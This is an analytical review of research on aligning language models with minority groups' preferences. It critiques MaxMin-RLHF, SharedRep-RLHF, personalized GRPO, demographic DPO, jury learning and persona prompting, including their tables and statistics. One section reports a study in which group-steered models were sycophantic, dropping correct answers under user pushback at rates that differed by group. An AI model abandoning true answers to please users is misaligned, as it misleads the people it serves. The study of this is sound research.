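MaxMin-RLHF is supposed to protect minority groups, but Mukherjee and colleagues repeated its film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities and found that the minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell. The minority had to make up about 20 percent of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

This happens because each group's reward model learns only from that group's judgements, so a small group's reward model learns from few comparisons and is prone to errors. A max-min objective magnifies these errors, because whenever the small group scores lowest, its reward model determines how the AI model is trained for everyone.

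SharedRep-RLHF, the method that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, assumes that groups have some tastes in common. It writes group $u$'s reward as

$$r_u(x,y)=\big\langle \phi(x,y),\; B\,w_u\big\rangle.$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers a language model computes from the prompt and answer. The matrix $B$, learned from everyone's data, combines these numbers into a few traits, such as brevity or positive tone. Only $w_u$, which sets how much each trait matters, is specific to group $u$. The reward models in the film-review test were built on GPT-2, which produces 768 such numbers. If a group supplies 100 comparisons, a separate reward model must learn 768 weights from them, while the shared version must learn only how to mix two traits.

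Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for every group that depends on the total number of comparisons, not on the number from that group. This can't be right in general, because if a group supplied no comparisons, nobody could know how it mixes the traits, however much data the other groups provided. Sharing reduces how much data a small group needs, but the group must still supply some.

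In their version of the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority's score gave 70 percent of the weight to positive sentiment and 30 percent to brevity. In a second test, a model solved school mathematics problems. Both groups gave 20 percent of the weight to a correct answer, but the majority gave the rest to brevity and the minority gave it to detailed Socratic explanation. The table shows the minority's average score, where higher is better. "True rewards" means max-min training with the groups' actual scoring rules instead of learned ones.

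| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

In the review test, SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF for the minority at every minority share. It also did better for the majority, whose average score with a 1 percent minority was 0.693, compared with 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF. But the test favored SharedRep-RLHF because Mukherjee and colleagues made both groups prefer brevity, and the method could benefit from that shared preference.

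In mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF did better when the minority's share was 10 percent or less and worse at 15 and 20 percent. This is plausible, since a larger group can support its own reward model and loses something by sharing. It is harder to explain why MaxMin-RLHF scored much lower with a 5 percent minority than with a 1 percent one, and why SharedRep-RLHF scored slightly lower as the minority's share grew. Training runs probably vary by more than the published error margins of 0.002 to 0.004.

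In a third test, on chat, the majority cared about both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the minority cared only about helpfulness. This time the majority had the lower score. With a 1 percent minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues count this as a gain for the minority, but it failed by the max-min standard because the score of the worst-served group, the majority, fell.

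It also shows that a "minority" in a simulation can be a minority only in its share of the data. The group that gained was the one that didn't mind harmful answers, and it had no other disadvantage.

### Comparing a group's rewards with its own past

The methods described so far change which group's preferences drive the training. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, left the groups' weights alone and changed how training measures success. They started from group-relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the others. If answer $i$ has reward $R_i$, and the sampled answers have an average reward of $\mu_G$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_G$, the update depends on

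$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_G}{\sigma_G}.$$

Positive values make an answer more likely and negative values make it less likely. The personalized version compares the answer with all the rewards that training has so far recorded for the user's preference cluster $p$:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

Wang and colleagues argue that the ordinary version favours the majority because a model can please some clusters more easily than others. Their argument has a gap, because the ordinary version compares only answers to the same prompt and user profile, so it never compares a hard-to-please user's rewards with an easy-to-please user's.

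Their worked example doesn't close this gap. Suppose each answer either passes or fails, and a share $\rho$ of a cluster's answers pass. Under the ordinary version, the average size of $\hat A_i$ is about $2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, which is 1.0 for a cluster with a 50 percent pass rate but only 0.6 for clusters with pass rates of 10 or 90 percent, so those clusters have less influence on the updates. The personalized version gives exactly the same sizes when the cluster's average reward, $\rho$, and standard deviation, $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, are put into the formula for $\tilde A_i$, although Wang and colleagues write that it corrects the imbalance.

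The two versions do differ when the answers to one prompt are unusually good or bad for the cluster. Suppose a cluster's answers pass 30 percent of the time, but every sampled answer to one prompt passes. The ordinary version gives each of those answers a value of zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. The personalized version gives each one about +1.5. This extra signal might explain why the method learns faster, but both large and small clusters can receive it.

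The main test used MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 real people. Wang and colleagues sorted the users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to pick from a short list the film that a user watched next. The table gives the percentage of correct picks and the gap in percentage points between the best- and worst-served clusters. Variational preference learning is an earlier method that infers each user's preferences from their behaviour.

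| Training method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group-relative policy optimization | 71.9 | 12.5 |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3 | 23.2 |
| Personalized, 1 cluster | 73.0 | 10.1 |
| Personalized, 10 clusters | 75.7 | 11.3 |
| Personalized, 20 clusters | 75.7 | 6.9 |
| Personalized, 50 clusters | 74.1 | 26.9 |
| Personalized, 10 clusters with random labels | 72.0 | 18.4 |

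With ten clusters, the accuracy gain over the ordinary version is statistically significant ($p = 0.009$). Its size is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 65.8 and 63.8 percent for the two methods when there are four films to choose from.

The narrower gap is much less convincing. Wang and colleagues point out that with random labels, the method uses a single running average, as the one-cluster version does. The two should therefore give nearly identical results. Their accuracies are close, but their gaps are 18.4 and 10.1 points. If the gap can differ by 8 points between nearly equivalent procedures, a narrowing from 12.5 to 11.3 means very little. The one-cluster version, which doesn't distinguish between groups, also had a smaller gap than the ten-cluster version.

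Variational preference learning was almost as accurate as the personalized method, but its gap was nearly twice that of ordinary training. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have counted it as an improvement.

### From simulated groups to real minorities

Simulation is best at isolating one cause. Chakraborty and colleagues changed the ratio between the simulated groups from 1:1 to 10:1 but kept each group's preferences the same, so the loss of accuracy for the smaller group must have come from the mix of data. No survey or audit of a released model can establish the cause as directly.

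An August 2026 study of preference averaging, which covers a method called preference-aware RLHF, assigned 20 simulated raters to its "majority" and 20 to its "minority". Because the two groups were the same size, the study can't show how having fewer raters affects a group.

Simulations are also a poor guide to how much real minorities lose when they are outvoted. Suppose a group prefers B with probability $q$, but the model always gives A. The share of the group's judgements that match the model's answer is then $2q-1$ lower than if the model always gave B. Simulated raters who all follow the same one-line instruction have a $q$ close to 1, so for them this share falls by nearly 100 percentage points. For a group that splits 60 to 40, it falls by 20 points. Real demographic groups are often divided, as the safety ratings in DICES showed.

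Most of the simulated groups differ in the length, tone or difficulty of the answers they prefer. A developer can often satisfy these preferences by asking users what they want, and an answer that is too long harms few people. But when groups disagree about whether a joke demeans a religion, the answer that one group prefers can harm another.

None of these experiments tested for stereotyping, and in one of them a better score could reflect more of it. Wang and colleagues invented seven music reviewers, including Alex, a 40-year-old mechanic with a high-school education who loves heavy metal, and Sofia, a 29-year-old marketing coordinator who loves reggaeton. A language model generated a likely writing style for each reviewer, including whether their vocabulary would be simple or complex, and wrote reviews in that style. Training then rewarded a second model for using the same wording. If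 the first model wrote crudely for Alex because he is a mechanic, the second would receive higher rewards for doing the same, and this would appear in the results as better service to people like Alex.

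## Training on ratings from real demographic groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the ratings of 1,095 people recruited online, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Unlike simulated raters, these people did not have preferences assigned by a researcher. Each person rated five chatbot responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, gender stereotyping and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

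All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The responses came from an open model without safety filtering. To vary them, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. The final set had 1,761 responses, each rated by 3.1 people on average.

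### How the groups' ratings differed

The paper estimated 70 group effects while holding people's other characteristics constant. Seven were significant, all with a p-value of 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce about one at that level. The last column of the table shows how likely a member of the named group would be to agree that a response was, for example, toxic, if an otherwise similar person in the comparison group had a 50 percent chance of agreeing.

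| Group | Compared with | Quality rated | Odds ratio | 50 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45 |
| Men | Women | Gender stereotyping | 0.79 | 44 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56 |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59 |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61 |
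| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37 |

The abstract reports that men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, but that figure is a difference in odds. The difference in how often men and women would call a response toxic is closer to 5 percentage points.

Black participants' toxicity ratings were almost the same as white participants' (an odds ratio of 1.02). If Black participants had simply been more willing to agree with any statement, these ratings would have been higher too. The two groups also rated gender stereotyping similarly, but this is little evidence about racial stereotyping because the prompts were about gender.

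Small groups are again the hardest to study. Middle Eastern and North African participants had the same estimated odds ratio for emotional awareness as Black participants, 1.44. But there were only 23 of them, compared with 138 Black participants, so their result could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.10$). Even fewer participants used "they" as their pronoun (18) or were American Indian or Alaska Native (six).

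### Training on one group's ratings at a time

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' ratings. They compared women with men on toxicity. On emotional awareness, they compared liberals with conservatives and white participants with Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

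Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'. The 0.046 difference means GPT-4o-mini found emotional awareness in about five more of every 100 answers. For comparison, training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083.

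The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on Black people's ratings serves Black people worse, because no Black users judged the trained models' answers. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so they may value qualities that GPT-4o-mini's scores don't reflect. If so, a model that learned those qualities would serve Black users better but score lower. Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with 85 percent of them, but that check is too small to show whether the scores favour one group's idea of empathy.

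Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive approaches make models safer. Taken at face value, though, the scores would be a reason to leave Black, conservative and male raters out of the training data.

The cause of the differences is also uncertain. The higher average ratings from Black and conservative participants can't explain them by themselves. If a group rated every response one point higher, the responses would stay in the same order, so the pairs of preferred and rejected responses used for DPO would also be the same, apart from extra ties at the top of the scale. The groups may have ranked the responses differently, or they may just have rated different ones, since each person saw five drawn at random.

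Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, so the results could partly reflect chance. The agreement among the seven models doesn't rule this out, because they all learned from the same sets of ratings. A useful control would be to split one group's ratings in half at random, train a model on each half and see how much the two models differ.

### Testing models against each group's own judgements

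An earlier experiment did compare models with what the groups themselves said, although it trained classifiers rather than chatbots. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 Americans pairs of online comments that differed only in the group they mentioned. For example, one comment asked how many Muslims lived in the reader's town, and the other asked the same about Lutherans. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one comment, then guessed what the average American would answer.

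Education made the largest difference to people's own answers. Compared with people who had a bachelor's degree, the odds of accepting different treatment were 0.79 times as high for those with only a high-school education and 0.56 times as high for those who had not finished high school. Political independents were less accepting of different treatment than Democrats. According to the published odds ratios, people aged 38 and over were also less accepting than younger people, but the paper's text describes the opposite. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity had no clear effect.

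LGBTQ+ people's odds of expecting the average American to accept different treatment were 1.25 times as high as other people's. Their own answer matched their guess about the average American 73 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for people over 67.

Agis Lerner and colleagues trained their classifiers on those guesses. They needed more data than their own survey provided, and most of the older data they added contained only guesses about the average American. The classifiers therefore learned how each group sees the majority, which is not the same as what the group itself prefers. The older data also didn't record education or LGBTQ+ identity, so the training covered only gender, race, age and politics.

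The table shows the results by race. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "unfair" and "not unfair" answers, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| Training data | Accuracy on non-white people's answers | Accuracy on white people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white annotators | 55.6 | 58.1 |
| White annotators | 58.4 | 66.5 |
| Everyone | 57.4 | 64.5 |

The classifiers trained on non-white annotators' answers were the least accurate for both groups, including the non-white annotators themselves. They also had the smallest gap between the groups, 2.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the classifiers trained on everyone's answers, so a developer who looked only at the gap would choose them.

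Group size may partly explain this pattern, since there were about 1,000 non-white annotators and 1,600 white ones. But it can't fully explain it, because classifiers trained on the 438 annotators under 38 outperformed those trained on the 2,160 older ones, even at predicting older people's answers. Agis Lerner and colleagues suggest that the amount of data and the level of disagreement within each group both matter, but they leave the question open.

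### Combining the group models

They then combined the group classifiers into an ensemble that gives each classifier one vote, regardless of how many people supplied its training data. For 9 of 24 intersections of gender, race, age and politics, the ensemble was significantly more accurate than a single classifier trained on everyone's data, and it was not significantly less accurate for any. Accuracy rose most for non-white Republican women aged 38 and over, from 44.7 to 54.8 percent, but this group had only five people, and the ensemble still predicted their answers little better than a coin toss.

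Among the nine broad groups, eight gained:

| Group | Single classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 66.1 |
| Men | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| Non-white | 56.5 | 60.5 |
| White | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Under 38 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 38 and over | 61.3 | 66.0 |
| Democrats | 57.7 | 61.4 |
| Independents | 66.0 | 70.6 |
| Republicans | 61.7 | 63.1 |

This example from real data fits the milder criticism of these methods, that they help most groups but help the worst-served ones less. The gap between white and non-white people grew from 6.5 to 7.9 points, and the gap between the age groups nearly doubled, from 5.5 to 10.4. Across all nine groups, the difference between the best and worst served rose from 10.2 to 15.0 points. People under 38, who made up only 17 percent of annotators, gained nothing and were the worst-served group both before and after.

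It is also unclear whether giving the groups equal votes caused the improvement. Combining several models usually makes predictions more accurate because some of their errors cancel out. That would explain why white people, the larger racial group, gained at least as much as non-white people. Comparing the results with those of an ensemble of nine classifiers trained on random subsets of annotators would show how much of the gain comes from using demographic groups.

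### Majority vote or every rating?

Ali and colleagues also tested ways to handle disagreement about the same response. They trained the seven models on toxicity ratings processed in five ways. The table shows how far toxicity fell below the untrained models' level and how many labels each version of the data contained. The last label count is an estimate based on the paper's finding that people disagreed on 85 percent of the responses.

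| Treatment of disagreement | Labels | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than taking the majority vote did. The paper attributes this to voting suppressing minority perspectives, which carry information about safety. A simpler explanation is that some versions were trained on less data. The lack of data almost certainly accounts for much of the poor result from requiring full agreement, which discards about 85 percent of the responses.

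The averaged ratings help to separate the two explanations. They provide one label per response, as majority vote does, yet they worked almost as well as keeping everything. So the number of labels can't be the main reason that majority vote did worse, unless the averages somehow produced many more usable training pairs. (The paper does not report how many pairs each version produced.)

But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either. A response that one person rates 1 and another rates 5 gets a 3, exactly as if both had been neutral. The two best treatments have something else in common, which is that every person's rating affects the result. More ratings make for a more reliable label, whoever supplies them. Agreement between raters on toxicity was about 0.38 among both men and women, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If $\alpha$ is roughly the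 share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves, the corresponding share for an average of $k$ ratings is

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.38$, this is 0.38 for a single rating and about 0.65 for the average of three.

Majority vote loses most of that benefit when there are so few raters. Two people who disagree always tie, and so do three people who choose three different points on the scale. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so many of their "majority" labels were one person's rating. This would explain why majority vote did barely better than choosing a rating at random.

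The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding ratings, but weak evidence that the views of demographic minorities make models safer. An outvoted rater could belong to any demographic group. For example, a man who saw nothing wrong with an insult could be outvoted by two women who called it toxic. To test whether minorities' views make models safer, researchers could train one model without one demographic minority's ratings and another without the same number of randomly chosen ratings, then compare the two.

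Keeping every rating is also ordinary pooling without a vote beforehand, so the comparison shows that pooling can do better than majority vote. This fits the earlier calculation, where voting shrank a minority's support before training began. Agis Lerner and colleagues likewise found that classifiers trained on majority votes were less accurate than those trained on every answer. Neither result shows that treating groups separately does better than pooling.

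Other training choices also affected toxicity more than whether the ratings came from men or women. Toxicity fell by 0.198 with a two-point rating scale, compared with 0.242 with the five-point scale, although the two-point version left out all neutral ratings and so also had less data. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for toxicity alone, and did no better on emotional awareness than training on emotional awareness alone. When the researchers replaced DPO with group-relative policy optimization for the combined task, toxicity fell by only 0.020.

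### Choosing a jury

Pooling every rating keeps the minority's judgements in the data but gives them influence only in proportion to their number. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets a developer choose how much influence each group has. Its model predicts how each person in a dataset would rate the toxicity of a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's demographic groups and an individual identifier. The developer specifies the make-up of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men with a given racial mix. The system repeatedly draws juries that match from the people in the dataset, averages each jury's predicted ratings and reports the median of those averages.

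Suppose women would rate a comment 2.0 on the scale from 0 to 4, men would rate it 0.6, and the system labels a comment toxic if its average rating is above 1. A jury of three women and nine men averages 0.95, so the comment stays up. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 1.07, and the comment comes down. The system can search for the smallest such change that would reverse a decision, so the developer can see how much the decision depends on who sits on the jury.

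The predictions were much better than those of a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. The table shows the average error in predicting individual ratings, so lower is better.

| Annotators | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Here the classifier predicted every group's ratings better, and the gap between groups narrowed from 0.29 to 0.08. Predictions improved most for Black annotators, whose ratings the standard classifier had predicted worst. This is the clearest improvement for a racial minority in any of these experiments, though it measures how well a classifier predicts people's ratings, not how well a chatbot answers people.

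Most of the improvement came from using individual identities. A version given people's groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so group labels account for about a third of the improvement. A chatbot's new users have no past ratings, so their results would be closer to those of the version without identities.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. White people made up 74 percent of the dataset's annotators but only about a quarter of the moderators' jurors. The form may have encouraged this, because it offered seven racial categories for twelve seats and the average jury included between five and six of them. The new juries changed 14 percent of the decisions about comments. Jury learning also predicted these jurors' ratings better than the standard classifier, with an error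 of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

The tool makes the weighting visible and easy to change, but it doesn't stop a developer who has no wish to protect a minority from using it to assemble an all-white jury.

### When demographic information helps

The value of group labels also depends on what a developer wants to predict. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on three sets of ratings, including DICES, to predict whether a person would find a text offensive. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographic profile, and some of these had to reason about how someone with that profile might react to the text.

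Demographic information did not improve predictions of individual ratings. Balanced accuracy was 58.3 percent without it, 58.0 percent with it and 56.5 percent with the added reasoning. The information did improve estimates of averages across raters. The squared error in estimating what share of a group would be offended fell from 0.198 to about 0.180, and the error for the whole set of raters fell from 0.120 to 0.075 with reasoning.

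The explanation is statistical. If individual quirks have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error in predicting the average judgement of $n$ people is

$$\text{error in the predicted average} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Demographic information can reduce only the first term. The second term is large enough to hide a small improvement when there is one rater, but it is 50 times smaller when there are 50. A minority group with three or four raters per text is close to the one-rater case, so even a real improvement for that group would be hard to detect.

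The benefit for minorities is also smaller than the averages suggest. Demographic information improved the estimate for everyone together more than the estimates for separate groups. After training, the models correctly predicted whether most of a group would be offended about 63 percent of the time, with or without demographic information.

### Better predictions do not mean fewer stereotypes

None of these experiments tested whether training made a model's statements about minorities more or less stereotyped. As of 2026, no study seems to have trained a chatbot on several real groups' ratings together and then run such a test.

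Higher accuracy could mean more prejudice in the classifiers that Agis Lerner and colleagues trained, because accuracy measures agreement with the annotators. If many people in a group think that a moderator may delete a rude comment about Muslims but should leave the same comment about Lutherans alone, a more accurate classifier reproduces that double standard more faithfully.

Ali and colleagues could have run a test with the 5,475 ratings of gender stereotyping they collected, but they did not train on these ratings or score the trained models for stereotyping. The ratings do suggest a reason for concern about training on emotional awareness, because participants also found stereotypes in 33.5 percent of the responses they considered emotionally aware. Without the percentage for the other responses, we cannot tell whether emotional awareness made stereotyping more likely. When one user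 asked why women are such a pain, the chatbot replied that they are a blessing to humanity and called them "caring, compassionate, and nurturing". Training that rewarded replies like this could make a model kinder to women but also more likely to stereotype them, and a score for emotional awareness would not detect the stereotyping.

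## Steering a model towards one group at a time

Steering gives each group its own version of a model, so larger groups' preferences can't override those of smaller groups. But the model may still learn some groups' preferences better than others', or imitate a stereotype of a group instead of its members.

### Learning a group's preferences from a few examples

Training a whole model for each group takes more data than most small groups have. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, tried to manage with a handful of examples per group. They left the language model unchanged and added a small network that practises on many groups until it can infer the preferences of a new one:

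1. The language model converts each survey question, paired with one possible answer, into a list of numbers $x_i$. The share of the group that chose this answer is its score $y_i$.
2. The training algorithm picks a group at random, shows the network $m$ of that group's scores and hides the other $n-m$.
3. The network predicts the hidden scores and adjusts itself to maximise
$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; x_{1:m},\, y_{1:m}\big)\Big].$$

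After this practice, the network can read a few of an unfamiliar group's scores and predict the rest without further training.

The tests used two language models from 2023 and covered 22 groups of Americans and 14 countries. When the network was given 15 or 20 examples, its predictions for unfamiliar groups matched the real answers 7.1 percent better than the next-best method's in the American data and 8.4 percent better in the international data. Adding a description of the group to the network's input made its predictions slightly worse. In the most favourable setting, the match fell from 0.946 to 0.926, where 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small network contains too little information about the world to use a group's name.

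The American groups included Black, Asian and Hispanic people, Jews, Hindus and Muslims, but the published scores are averages over groups, so we can't tell from them whether any of these minorities gained less than others or even lost. The test was also easier than adapting to a minority unlike the training groups would be, because the 22 groups overlap. For example, the network could have been trained on liberals and then tested on Democrats.

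The method needs answers to fewer questions, but someone must still survey enough of a group's members, because each example records how the whole group's answers split. The paper acknowledges that the method will also learn any of the group's preferences that are hostile to others.

### Equal training, unequal gains

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* reports results for each group. The researchers used a language model to rewrite each Pew survey question as a casual message to a chatbot, and to write replies that each supported one of the survey's answer options. In each group's training pairs, the preferred reply supported the group's most popular answer and the rejected reply supported another option. For example, when Pew asked about the emphasis on encouraging girls, Democrats most often answered "too little" and Republicans "about right", so their training pairs favoured different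 replies.

The study used 1,065 questions for training and 265 others for testing. Groups it compared, such as men and women, had the same questions and the same number of pairs. The researchers steered each of the four models, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, in three ways: with a one-line description in the prompt, by supervised tuning on the preferred replies, and by DPO on the pairs.

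The main measure was how often a model's most probable stance matched the group's most popular answer. The table shows this percentage before and after DPO, averaged over the four models.

| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5 | 53.4 | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9 | 41.7 | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0 | 48.2 | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8 | 43.6 | 2.8 |
| High school or less | 39.1 | 45.5 | 6.4 |
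| Some college | 41.2 | 48.4 | 7.2 |
| College graduates | 40.1 | 47.8 | 7.7 |
| Low income | 40.5 | 49.4 | 8.9 |
| Middle income | 40.6 | 47.4 | 6.8 |
| High income | 39.8 | 46.2 | 6.4 |
| Never married | 40.3 | 49.1 | 8.8 |
| Previously married | 40.0 | 46.4 | 6.4 |
| Married or living with a partner | 40.0 | 44.9 | 4.9 |

Every group gained, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened in all five comparisons. It grew from 5.6 to 11.7 points for politics, 1.8 to 4.6 for gender, 0.4 to 4.2 for marital status, 0.8 to 3.2 for income and 2.1 to 2.9 for education.

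The researchers resampled the test questions 1,000 times to check whether these results depended on which questions were used. The differences in gains were statistically significant for politics, gender and marital status, but not for income or education. The 95 percent interval for marital status, 0.1 to 6.7 points, barely excludes zero.

Women clearly gained more than men, and the gender gap probably, but not certainly, grew. Men started 1.8 points ahead, so women's gain had to exceed men's by over 3.6 points for women to end up with a larger lead than men had held. The interval for the difference in gains runs from 2.5 to 9.9 points, so a difference below 3.6 points remains possible.

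The study also trained each model only once per group and method, so some of the differences could come from random variation between training runs. This is less likely for the politics and gender orderings, which hold in all four models.

Steering left two disadvantaged groups better served than their counterparts. Women gained about three times as much as men and overtook them, and people on low incomes ended ahead of richer people. By contrast, Republicans started as the worst-served group and gained about half as much as Democrats. The study did not test race or religion, and it dropped people outside its categories, such as respondents who leaned towards neither party.

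Nobody knows why the gains differed. The researchers mention that tuned models already lean left, which could make Democratic answers easier to learn. A group's answers may also be easier to learn when its members mostly agree. The researchers suggest training on randomly assembled groups to see how unequal the gains are when the groups have no real differences, and they warn that unequal gains are not necessarily unfair.

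The study takes a group's most popular answer as its view, however narrow the lead, which may exaggerate differences between groups. If 46 percent of women choose one answer and 44 percent another, while men split 44 to 46, the study treats the two groups as opposed in its training pairs. This may help explain why men and women differ on 450 of the 1,065 training questions. In this example, DPO would also train the women's model against an answer that 44 percent of women gave.

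The training taught the models something specific to each group, rather than just pushing them towards generally popular answers. The researchers looked at questions where two groups had different favourite answers. The table compares how often models chose a group's favourite when steered towards that group and when steered towards a different one.

| Method | Steered towards this group | Steered towards another group |
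|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Description in the prompt | 30.2 | 28.2 |
| Supervised tuning | 37.7 | 30.3 |
| DPO | 40.6 | 28.0 |

DPO separated the groups best. The difference between the two columns was 27 points for politics but only 7 for marital status. For middle-income and previously married people, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Side effects on agreement with the user

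Survey answers record what a group likes to hear, so training on them might encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of truth. The researchers tested this with prompts that named no group. In one test, a model answered 1,000 factual questions, and after each answer the user said it didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. In other tests, the user suggested an answer, sometimes a wrong one, or described a personal conflict in which online commenters had judged the user at fault.

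The effect of steering on sycophancy depended on the group. When challenged after DPO, models steered towards Democrats abandoned a correct answer on 10 percent of the questions, compared with 13 percent for models steered towards Republicans. The figure was 10.7 percent for models steered towards college graduates and 13.2 percent for those steered towards people with a high-school education or less. Both differences were in the same direction in all four models, and sycophancy varied across the 13 groups by more than chance would explain ($p = 0.001$).

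This could be a form of unequal service that measuring how well a model matches a group's opinions would not reveal. If a developer gave people without a college education the model steered towards them, it would fit their opinions better than the original did, but it would hold to facts less firmly than the model steered towards graduates. The training did not target that difference, since the training pairs covered survey opinions and not the factual questions. However, the difference is only a few points and comes from single training runs.

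The conflict tests are harder to interpret. An AI judge rated how strongly each reply affirmed the user, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.9 for models steered towards Democrats and 2.7 for those steered towards Republicans. In one test, the user had left work for five hours while a grandmother was in hospital, and later clashed with a supervisor over a lunch break. One model sided with the user when steered towards Democrats and defended workplace rules when steered towards Republicans. The most similar training question asked whether people had reduced their working hours for their family, and the two groups' most popular answers were opposite. So the models may have adopted a group's moral outlook rather than become more or less sycophantic.

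Side effects in different directions can also cancel out in a combined score. Models steered towards Democrats affirmed users more but accepted their account of events less. Across all the steered models, the individual changes were on average twice as large as that score would suggest. Supervised tuning changed style the most, making every model much blunter, while DPO kept style closer to the original and still matched groups' opinions better.

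### Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

A model can also be steered by naming a group in the prompt, which doesn't require a survey as training on the group's answers does. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested how well such labels get a model to rate texts as a member of the group would. The study used 43,402 ratings by 971 people, from the same collection that Orlikowski and colleagues studied. On a five-point scale, people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. Twenty-three open models then rated the same texts, with and without a profile such as "you are White".

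The study compares the probability that a model gives each of the five ratings with the ratings that members of the group gave. Let $P_k$ be the model's total probability for the lowest $k$ points on the scale, and $Q_k$ the share of the group's ratings at those points. The match is

$$s = 1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\big|P_k-Q_k\big|,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 when they sit at opposite ends of the scale. The sum is the average number of points by which one would have to move the ratings to turn one distribution into the other.

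For example, one Reddit comment hopes that politicians will stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Told that it was a woman, Llama 3.1 70B gave the five ratings probabilities of 84, 13, 2, 1 and 0 percent. The calculation goes as follows:

| | Lowest point | Lowest two | Lowest three | Lowest four |
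|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The differences add up to 1.30, so the match is $1 - 1.30/4$, or about 0.67. The profile raised the match slightly, from 0.64, but it did so by making the model give most of the probability to the reaction one might expect from women, when the real women disagreed sharply.

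Without a profile, the models matched white and college-educated people best overall. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and converse, matched white raters better than Black raters by an average of 0.047, equivalent to moving 19 percent of the ratings by one point. In base models, which have had only pretraining, the gap was 0.089.

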